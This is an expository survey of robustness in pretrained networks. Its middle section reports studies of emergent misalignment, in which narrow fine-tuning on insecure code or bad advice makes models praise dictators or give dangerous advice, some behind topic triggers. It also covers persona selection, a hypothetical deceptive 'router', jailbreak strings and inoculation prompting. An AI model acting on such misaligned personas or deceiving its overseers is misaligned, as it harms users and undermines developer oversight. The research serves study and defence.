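If web data contain most ordinary kinds of image, a fair test needs images that are rare there. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard test of image corruptions, ImageNet-C, uses blur, noise and compression artefacts, all of which are common online. They designed six stranger distortions, applied them to ImageNet photographs at five strengths, and tested how well 58 models could sort the distorted images into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat".

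The table gives results for one large model, pretrained on two billion captioned web images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. It scored 99.8% on undistorted images. The last column gives its accuracy after further fine-tuning on other images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy | After training on the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Small image patches stuck over the photograph | 24.6% | 67.4% |
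| Photograph rebuilt from tiles of other pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Photograph rebuilt from bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Shifted strips and colours, like a digital glitch | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The distorted images still contained enough information to identify most of the objects, but pretraining had not taught the model to use it. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced, also had difficulty with the images.

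People found the distorted images hard too. In a laboratory, 19 volunteers looked at each image for up to 2.5 seconds and then chose a class. The best model was far more accurate than the best volunteer on the patches, shapes and checkerboards, and about as accurate on the other three distortions. However, people were more accurate than every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far better than any model at recognising distorted images. Models and people tended to make mistakes on different images, so the models probably use different visual cues.

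These results are hard to explain only by the presence of similar images in the training data. Mosaics and glitch art do exist online, but when Li and colleagues compared image features, they found that their distortions were considerably further from LAION than those of ImageNet-C. Broad pretraining therefore seems to give models some ability to extrapolate, as well as familiarity with many kinds of image. It is difficult to tell how much of each a given model has without access to its training data.

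### Language models under shift

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested 13 language models on seven datasets, training on one kind of text and testing on another, such as short reviews by film critics and then long reviews by the public. Pretrained Transformers usually lost much less accuracy than older models. On judging how similar two sentences are, an LSTM's score fell by over 35% on the new kind of text, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model trained to judge entailment on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

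Larger versions of BERT were no more robust than smaller ones, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text and more varied text, was more robust than the large BERT. The amount of text cannot fully explain robustness, because the older, less robust models used word vectors trained on about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion.

Pretrained models were also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to classify film reviews, then gave them unrelated text and checked whether their confidence dropped. The older models were often at least as confident on the unrelated text as on the reviews. The pretrained models always distinguished the two better than chance, but still confused them fairly often.

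The evidence is weaker than for images because Hendrycks and colleagues compared raw accuracy losses rather than effective robustness, and did not remove test-like text from the pretraining data. RoBERTa's pretraining data included a great deal of news, for instance, and some of the tests consisted of news. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found that pretrained Transformers gave less robust representations than older models when part of the data was noisy.

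### How fine-tuning can undo the gain

Adapting a pretrained network to a task can reduce its robustness. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of adapting image networks, mostly pretrained with CLIP or a similar method. The networks were trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted versions of them.

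| Layers trained | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training every layer of a pretrained network gave better results than training only the last layer on data like the training data, but generally worse results on data unlike it. The difference was greatest when networks trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings, where training only the last layer scored 79.7% and training every layer scored 55.5%. Training every layer was still better on the two tests that closely resembled the training data, one of which was ImageNetV2.

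A tiny network shows why. Suppose it predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) and the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has already found the right feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the task only requires v = 1. The last layer, v, is new and starts at 0, and x₂ is 0 in every training example.

If only the last layer learns, v rises to 1 and the network is right on all inputs. If both layers learn, b₁ rises along with v, because that also lowers the error, while b₂ stays at 1 because its input is always 0 in training. With very small training steps, the error reaches zero when v is about 0.79 and b₁ about 1.27, whose product is 1. But for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network now predicts 0.79 instead of 1. Fine-tuning has changed the feature for the familiar input but not for the unfamiliar one, so no single value of v is right for both. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

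The remedy is to train the last layer first and then all the layers together. In the example, v reaches 1 and the error reaches zero in the first stage, so the second stage changes nothing. In real networks the pretrained features are imperfect and the second stage can still improve them, but it changes them much less because the last layer is already nearly right. Howard and Ruder use a similar schedule, training the top layer first and then adding the others one at a time.

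Kumar and colleagues proved that, for two-layer linear networks with good pretrained features, error on shifted data stays high throughout ordinary fine-tuning, so stopping early does not solve the problem. In their experiments, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy on shifted test data even when they used that data to choose the stopping point, while last-layer training reached 67.1%. On one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images about 13% further than those of shifted images, a modest difference in the direction the theory predicts. Training the last layer first cut both movements by more than a factor of ten. The advantage of last-layer training under shift depends on good pretrained features. With a weaker pretraining method, full fine-tuning could be better on shifted data as well.

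### Why pretraining does not remove a bias in the task data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining helps a network to extrapolate but does not correct a bias in the data for the task. Their starting point is logistic regression, a linear model for choosing between two classes. They prove that gradient descent ends at

final weights = part fixed by the task data + part of the starting weights that the task data cannot affect

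This is close to the result for ordinary linear models that Shachaf and colleagues started from. In the example of cats and dogs, suppose the model has one weight for the setting and one for the lighting. Every training photograph was taken by day, so the lighting input is always 0, and training leaves the lighting weight at its starting value. That value may be sensible if the model was pretrained, but probably isn't if it started at random. The setting does vary across the training photographs, so training brings the setting weight to the same value from any start. If the setting helps to predict the label, the model will use it regardless of how it was pretrained.

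To test this in larger networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. For the in-support shifts, they either tinted the training images in a colour correlated with their class or changed how common each class was. For the out-of-support shifts, they either tinted the test images at random or turned them upside down. Pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness to the out-of-support shifts and almost none to the in-support ones, even when the last layer was trained first.

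When tested on natural shifts in the data, 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet gained at most 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, even though the largest had a billion weights. Some gained a lot on sketches, and the gains were much larger on sketches that did not look like ImageNet images than on those that did.

Pretrained networks fine-tuned on ImageNet make only small gains on ImageNetV2, but zero-shot CLIP holds up better. Fang and colleagues report that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy there, while CLIP loses only about 6. The most likely reason is that CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, as Radford and colleagues suggested, whereas fine-tuning on ImageNet teaches a pretrained network the same dataset-specific patterns that other networks learn from it.

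Warstadt and colleagues' finding that the public RoBERTa often preferred a grammatical rule to a shortcut is consistent with this argument. In their purely ambiguous tasks, the shortcut matched the label in every training sentence, so a test sentence that separated the two was unlike anything in the training data. The model had to extrapolate, and pretraining can determine how it does so. When 10% of the cats are outdoors, the training data contain cases that separate the two features, and in the linear model the starting weights no longer matter. Large networks trained for a limited time follow this pattern less closely. Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models made better use of a few counterexamples, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard as another form of extrapolation.

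If pretraining supplies the ability to extrapolate, the task data can be small as long as they are unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Networks trained to classify hair colour on the full collection did badly on blond men, with or without pretraining. The researchers then built a set of 64 images of women, half of them copies of the other half with only the hair colour changed. A pretrained network fine-tuned on this set was accurate and robust, and it worked on men although the set contained none. Networks trained from scratch on such data needed many more images to become as accurate.

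### Biases that come from pretraining

The same mechanism can preserve a bias through fine-tuning, if the bias is stored in a part of the pretrained weights that the task data cannot affect. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested this by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, so that the square became a sign of a dog. They pretrained networks on these images and adapted them to other tasks whose training images had no squares. When they added the square to test images, the adapted networks misclassified them much more often than networks pretrained on clean images did. The effect was weaker when they trained every layer on the new task than when they trained only the last, and it did not clearly depend on how many dog photographs had the square.

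Ordinary features can do the same. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. Even after it was fine-tuned on pictures of cats and dogs without people, the network was more likely to predict "dog" when a person was present. Networks pretrained on unmodified ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to a yellow circle, which ImageNet networks associate with tennis balls, although CIFAR-10 has no tennis balls. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were not.

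Training on task data that contradict the bias sometimes removes it. When the researchers placed yellow squares at random on the images of the new task, training all the layers removed the bias, but training only the last layer did not. They also pretrained a network on faces in which most old people were men and most young people were women. After they trained its last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women, the network was still more likely to call a man old. Freezing the pretrained layers keeps useful features from being distorted, but it also preserves the features that cause the bias.

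### Features that pretraining may never learn

All of this assumes that pretraining has learned the features a later task needs. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that pretraining on labelled data can permanently miss some of them. They choose conditions that favour pretraining, in which the later task is one of several sources mixed together in the pretraining data. Even then, they argue, a network pretrained on the mixture cannot always match one trained directly on the task with plenty of data.

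If a feature is correlated with the label in one source of pretraining data, it is also correlated with the label in the full mixture, unless the other sources cancel the correlation exactly. The network may still not learn the feature if another one already provides the same information about the labels. For example, if colour identifies nearly every bird in the pretraining images, learning beak shape hardly lowers the loss, even though a later task with black-and-white photographs would depend on beak shape.

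*On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision* (2017) reported competition between features in an experiment with handwritten digits. A network was given two images side by side, both informative about the label. As the left image became more informative, the network learned worse features for the right one, although the right image was as informative as before.

Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on limited data can hardly recover a missing feature. They assume that the weights stay close to their pretrained values, so that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features. This is often reasonable, but when Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned networks on chest X-rays, the weights moved further than those of networks trained from scratch. With enough data and large enough steps, a network can learn new features. Calling the loss of a feature permanent is therefore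 too strong in general, though it fits a frozen network or a small dataset, where people rely on pretraining most.

Most of the evidence that this is common in practice comes from published results that the argument could explain, which is weaker than a direct test. Hernandez and colleagues saw ossification in their smallest models, which is compatible with the argument, but they did not check which features were missing. The argument also applies most clearly to pretraining on class labels, where one feature can be enough to get the label right. Predicting the next word of varied text rewards many more features, because different passages depend on different ones. A language model therefore probably misses fewer features, but the same competition between features could still affect one that is useful only in rare text and usually has a good substitute.

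## Why narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly

Knowing who wrote a text makes its next word easier to predict. A legal brief and a villain's speech continue differently, and a writer's traits tend to go together, so someone who is cruel in one paragraph will probably be cruel in the next. A base model therefore learns to imitate many personas, which are characters with correlated traits.

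Personas make narrow fine-tuning data ambiguous. If every training example shows an assistant writing bad code, a model can fit the examples by learning to write bad code or by learning to answer as a harmful character would. The two rules give the same answers on the training data but very different ones elsewhere.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models can learn a broader rule from narrow fine-tuning. They fine-tuned chat assistants on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without warning the user. When asked about other subjects, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means conflicting with human values or with what the developers intended.

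The rate depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives Betley and colleagues' figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in code. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Only coherent answers with an alignment score below 30 counted as misaligned.

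Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. In another control, the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The assistant's answers were nearly the same with either request, so the code alone cannot explain the difference. The request changes what the answer implies about the assistant, because supplying a flawed example to a class is helpful and slipping a flaw into someone's program is not.

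Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or financial advice has the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. OpenAI researchers also found this effect after reinforcement learning and in models without safety training (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The training answers need not be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues caused some misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not cause it.

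Misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning is hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo it almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the harmful ones. When the lengths were equalised, repeated training could make the models misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately in eight open models. It found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently, so a single percentage is a poor description of what fine-tuning has changed.

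### Old names for birds

The same broadening happens with traits unrelated to harm. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned a model to use archaic bird names. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. None of the fine-tuning examples mentioned the date or the number of states, but the people who used those bird names in the pretraining text mostly lived in that period.

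*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeated a related experiment on Qwen3-14B. The training data only paired numbers with places, such as 91 with "Danzig", the German name of a city that is now Polish. After fine-tuning, the model began to express German nationalism and bring up the imperial and Nazi eras unprompted.

Training can also make the broader change depend on the topic of a question. In another experiment from the same paper, about 30% of the fish recipes in the training data contained a poisonous ingredient, while all the other recipes were safe. The model then gave dangerous advice on other matters when a question mentioned the sea.

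### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explain these results with an idea they credit to several earlier writers. Pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character.

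This is the Bayesian view of pretraining, with characters as the hypotheses. As an invented example, suppose that before fine-tuning the Assistant has a 95% probability of being a competent and honest programmer, a 4.9% probability of being a careless one and a 0.1% probability of being a malicious one. Suppose also that these characters put a security flaw into an answer 0.1%, 20% and 80% of the time, respectively. One flawed answer changes the three probabilities to about 8%, 85% and 7%. Five in a row raise the probability of malice to 95%.

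Carelessness causes insecure code more often than malice does, so it best explains a single flaw. But a careless programmer would get some answers right, so an unbroken series of flaws points to malice. If the user had asked for the flaw, all three characters would supply it about equally often, and seeing it would hardly change the probability of each character.

Fine-tuning follows this calculation only loosely. After 6,000 flawed answers, an exact Bayesian learner with these numbers would be practically certain that the Assistant was malicious, but most of the fine-tuned models' answers were still harmless. Marks and colleagues themselves think that equating fine-tuning with conditioning on evidence is too strong.

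They support this explanation with other experiments on generalisation. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model did so in German, although it had seen only descriptions of this behaviour and no examples.

Assistants also behave in ways that make more sense for a character than for a computer program. Claude has explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, it completed the thought by saying the goal was to make paperclips. This is a stock goal in stories about AI takeovers, and Marks and colleagues think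 post-training is very unlikely to have taught it.

The evidence from inside the networks comes mostly from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, with only a few active at a time. The OpenAI researchers found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and weakening it had the opposite effect. In pretraining documents, the feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters.

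*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects. The researchers then strengthened single features in the models fine-tuned on good advice, and one feature alone raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%. About a fifth of the features they had selected for their meaning caused misalignment, whereas randomly chosen ones almost never did.

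Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. This fits the persona selection model, because a story about a villain provides no evidence about how the Assistant behaves. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing caused the difference.

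### Behaviour that a persona may not explain

Some of the mistakes language models make do not look human. Models capable of advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Researchers can also construct near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, although it's hard to imagine a character who would be more willing to help after reading them.

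Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the limits of the network that simulates the character. An author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write characters who get it wrong. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the persona selection model hard to refute, because any strange behaviour can count as a failed imitation of a person. Much of the evidence for the model also predates it, and correctly predicting a new result would be stronger support.

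Researchers don't yet know whether anything besides the persona drives behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. In the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the characters. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate "router" view holds that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which persona answers.

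A router that selects which persona a network simulates could deceive people without any persona lying. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice in general but switch to Bob for questions about those Olympics. Bob's denial would be sincere, and examining either character would not reveal the deception.

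One experiment counts against the strictest form of the operating system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The network then continued the user's text, not the Assistant's, and wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model had no such preference across many versions of the test. Either the network has preferences of its own or the Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

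Marks and colleagues expect personas to explain most behaviour, because reusing characters from pretraining is a simple way to fit post-training data. Anguita and colleagues' penalty favours the same kind of reuse in a much simpler network. However, reinforcement learning has trained networks from random weights to play chess and Go at expert level, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a pretrained persona. Heavier reinforcement learning could therefore make language models less persona-like.

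### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

If the request determines what an answer implies about the Assistant, developers can change what a model learns by changing the request. Tan and colleagues tested this with inoculation prompting. They added a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) asking for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tuned the model with the rest of the data unchanged, and left the prompt out when they used the model.

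In their simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. All the training answers had both traits, so the instruction determined which one carried over to new prompts.

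Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A prompt that described the security flaws also reduced misalignment, but a similarly worded one that did not mention them had no effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

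Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction works by making the training answers less surprising, which lowers the loss so that training changes the model's general behaviour less. To test this, they first taught a small model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. What a model learns from a narrow dataset therefore depends on what it has learned before.

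Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly an instruction drew out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tended to inoculate against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. However, some instructions that drew out a lot of flattery inoculated poorly against it.

Inoculated models can still show the behaviour they were inoculated against. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt as mild as "You write insecure code" could bring back broad misalignment in inoculated models, and the models trained on code for a security course behaved similarly. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought a behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it had been in during training.

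*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to set the harmful examples apart with an invented cue word. Prompts that resembled the training cue raised a misalignment score on unfamiliar questions from 0.17 to between 0.27 and 0.37. Even instructions that negated the cue often had this effect. The models had learned to behave badly in a context whose boundaries differed from those the researchers intended.

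### Changing what the pretraining text says about AI

These experiments changed the fine-tuning data and kept the pretrained model fixed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did the reverse. They pretrained four language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of general text and varied only the text about AI systems. They trained the baseline on the ordinary text. For the second model, they removed most documents about AI. For the third, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly. For the fourth, they added the same amount of text in which AI systems behaved well.

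The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Tice and colleagues had written synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. They held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether the effect would extend beyond the situations in the documents. The table shows how often each base model, prompted to act as an AI assistant, chose the misaligned action.

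| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations like those in the documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random between two options would give 50%. The baseline and the model trained on extra text about bad behaviour both scored close to that, so the experiment doesn't show that web text makes models prefer misaligned actions, although averages near 50% could hide firm choices on individual questions. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices. Extra text about good behaviour had the largest and clearest effect, which was a strong preference for aligned actions, even on questions with no matching documents.

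Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The pretraining data still affected the models' behaviour afterwards. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AI.

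The model trained with text on badly behaved AI started above the baseline but ended below it after post-training. One possible reason is that a model that already represents bad behaviour clearly is easier to train away from it. This makes it hard to predict the finished assistant's behaviour from the base model's score. Timing also mattered. Adding a tenth as much text on well-behaved AI, only in the last 1% of base-model training, gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training without the system prompt, compared with 13.2% when the text was present throughout.

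The extra text lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics chip, so the researchers ran each version only once and could not measure how much results vary by chance. Their post-training was also simpler than that of leading companies.

The most important limitation is the multiple-choice test. It measures which of two actions a model selects when shown both, and the synthetic documents described AI systems making very similar choices. A model could learn that an AI assistant in such a story picks the good option without behaving any better during a long task in which nobody lists the options. Models of this size can't do such tasks well enough to test whether this happens.

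Tice and colleagues improved their models' prior by pretraining on text about well-behaved AI, but fine-tuning on narrow harmful data still caused emergent misalignment across a broad range of behaviour. A Bayesian learner could behave this way too, since thousands of consistent examples can outweigh a favourable prior.

### Other explanations for the broad change

Emergent misalignment may occur because training finds a broad solution more easily than a narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that a generally misaligned model is much easier to reach than one that misbehaves only on the training topic, judging by the efficiency and stability of each solution. This is compatible with the persona selection model, which suggests that if pretraining has already produced a harmful character,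 fine-tuning only has to make it more prominent, whereas misbehaving on one topic alone requires a new exception.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning rate during fine-tuning on risky financial advice, looking for a narrower solution that fitted the data equally well with less broad misalignment. In most cases, the better a model fitted the harmful data, the more misaligned it became. When tested on at least 200 questions, no run scored more than about 4 points better on alignment, on a 100-point scale, than another run that fitted the data less well.

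On the larger question sets, most of the fine-tuned models tended to give harmful answers to the same questions that their base models had answered harmfully, with an average correlation of about 0.3. The internal activity that a question produced in the base model predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning. Pretraining therefore influences where the misalignment appears, but different harmful datasets also produced different patterns from the same model.

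The correlation with the base model would also be expected if narrow fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training and older behaviour returns, which is the explanation *Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours. In one of the June 2026 study's tests, even the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions caused some misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. Weakened safety training can't be the whole explanation, because misalignment also occurs in models without safety training, and good advice in Vetter and colleagues' experiments caused almost none. People wrote the chemistry answers, so machine-written phrasing is not necessary for misalignment, and the web documents more likely failed to cause it because they lacked the question-and-answer form.

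Nadaf tried to separate two accounts. Under the inference account, harmful data are evidence about who is speaking. Under the accumulation account, the weight changes that fit the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers after describing the speaker as reckless and after describing them as careful, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. The differences for four unrelated topics had an overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, against less than 0.001 by chance.

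When Nadaf blocked these shared directions of activity throughout harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Something like a persona therefore existed before the harmful fine-tuning. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and Nadaf found them in a model that had already gone through post-training, so their origin in pretraining is unproven. Nadaf also did not reproduce the original contrast in this model. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and fine-tuning on the same code for a security course gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

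Different harmful datasets can produce different misaligned personas. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned a model on six such datasets and found that the resulting personas differed in how accurately the models reported their own misbehaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart, as well as making the Assistant darker.

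Broad change can also occur without characters. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built an artificial language in which each task has two acceptable answers, such as the first or last step of a sequence, and arbitrarily labelled one aligned and the other misaligned. They pretrained a small network on a mixture of both, trained it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer to one task in one domain (the artificial counterpart of a topic).

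The misaligned answer spread to other domains, although nothing in the data corresponded to a malicious speaker, and it spread mainly within the same task. Larger language models showed a similar pattern with ordinary text. Fine-tuning them on harmful medical advice affected their advice about sport more than their summaries of medical text. Computation shared within a task can therefore explain some of the spread that a persona would also explain.

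Askin and colleagues varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% and found that its effect depended on the task. For the easiest task, fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers in other domains by 15 to 18 points, whatever the share. For the hardest task, the increase grew from about 7 points to 15 as the share rose. It also grew from 20% to 37% of the change in the domain used for fine-tuning, so the larger effect was not only due to that domain becoming more misaligned. If language models behave similarly, pretraining text will matter most for fine-tuning on tasks that a model has not learned well.

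## Which findings from before large-scale pretraining still hold

Most of what researchers knew about neural networks in the 2010s came from networks trained from scratch on a single dataset. If much of a network's bias now comes from pretraining, some of those findings may apply only to networks that start from random weights. One possible rule is that pretraining overturns findings about what such networks tend to learn, but not findings about worst-case inputs, which someone has chosen to make a trained network fail. Researchers have since tested five well-known early findings on pretrained models, and the results can be used to check this rule.

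### Small changes that fool a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the change r that solves

minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) = l

where f is the network's classification and every pixel of x + r must stay between 0 and 1. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the error, whereas this search leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels. The altered images became known as adversarial examples.

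"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) showed that every network studied could be made to misclassify images by small, deliberately chosen changes. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, labelled every one of a set of altered photographs an ostrich, though people could hardly see the changes. These averaged 0.65% of the brightness range, less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image. Random noise did far less damage. When noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added to handwritten digits, people found them hard to read, yet a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes chosen to cause errors cut accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.06.

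Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Earlier researchers had attributed them to overfitting and extreme nonlinearity. Suppose a unit multiplies each of 1,000 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and sums the results. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the sum changes by about 0.03. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up to 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. Many tiny changes can therefore have a large effect if someone chooses their directions to match the weights.

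If overfitting caused adversarial examples, more data should have eliminated them. Under the linear explanation, they should persist in any network whose parts are mostly linear, including a pretrained Transformer. One of the 2013 experiments hinted that they would survive pretraining. It used a network with about a billion weights that had learned without labels from 10 million YouTube images, and the researchers trained only a small car detector on top of it. Adversarial examples fooled that detector too.

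Large pretrained models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Attackers can find image changes that mislead models such as CLIP, and the near-gibberish strings that make chat assistants comply with harmful requests are a text version of the same attack. Many adversarial examples also work on networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues found this even between networks with different architectures or training images.

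The first version of adversarial training added adversarial examples to the training data and kept replacing them as the network changed. On handwritten digits it cut the test error to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a penalty on large weights. Adversarial training is still the main partial remedy for image models. It helps most against the kind of change used in training, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, as it did in Taori and colleagues' tests on video frames. Developers of chat assistants do something similar when they train a model to refuse known attack prompts, and attackers then look for new ones.

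### Learning a new task without losing the old one

The weight changes that teach a network a new task can ruin its performance on an old one. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. It happens because the loss covers only the current data, so nothing in training protects earlier skills. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) compared methods designed to prevent it and found that they did much worse than training on all the data together. This suggested that networks would need new algorithms or stored copies of their old data to keep learning.

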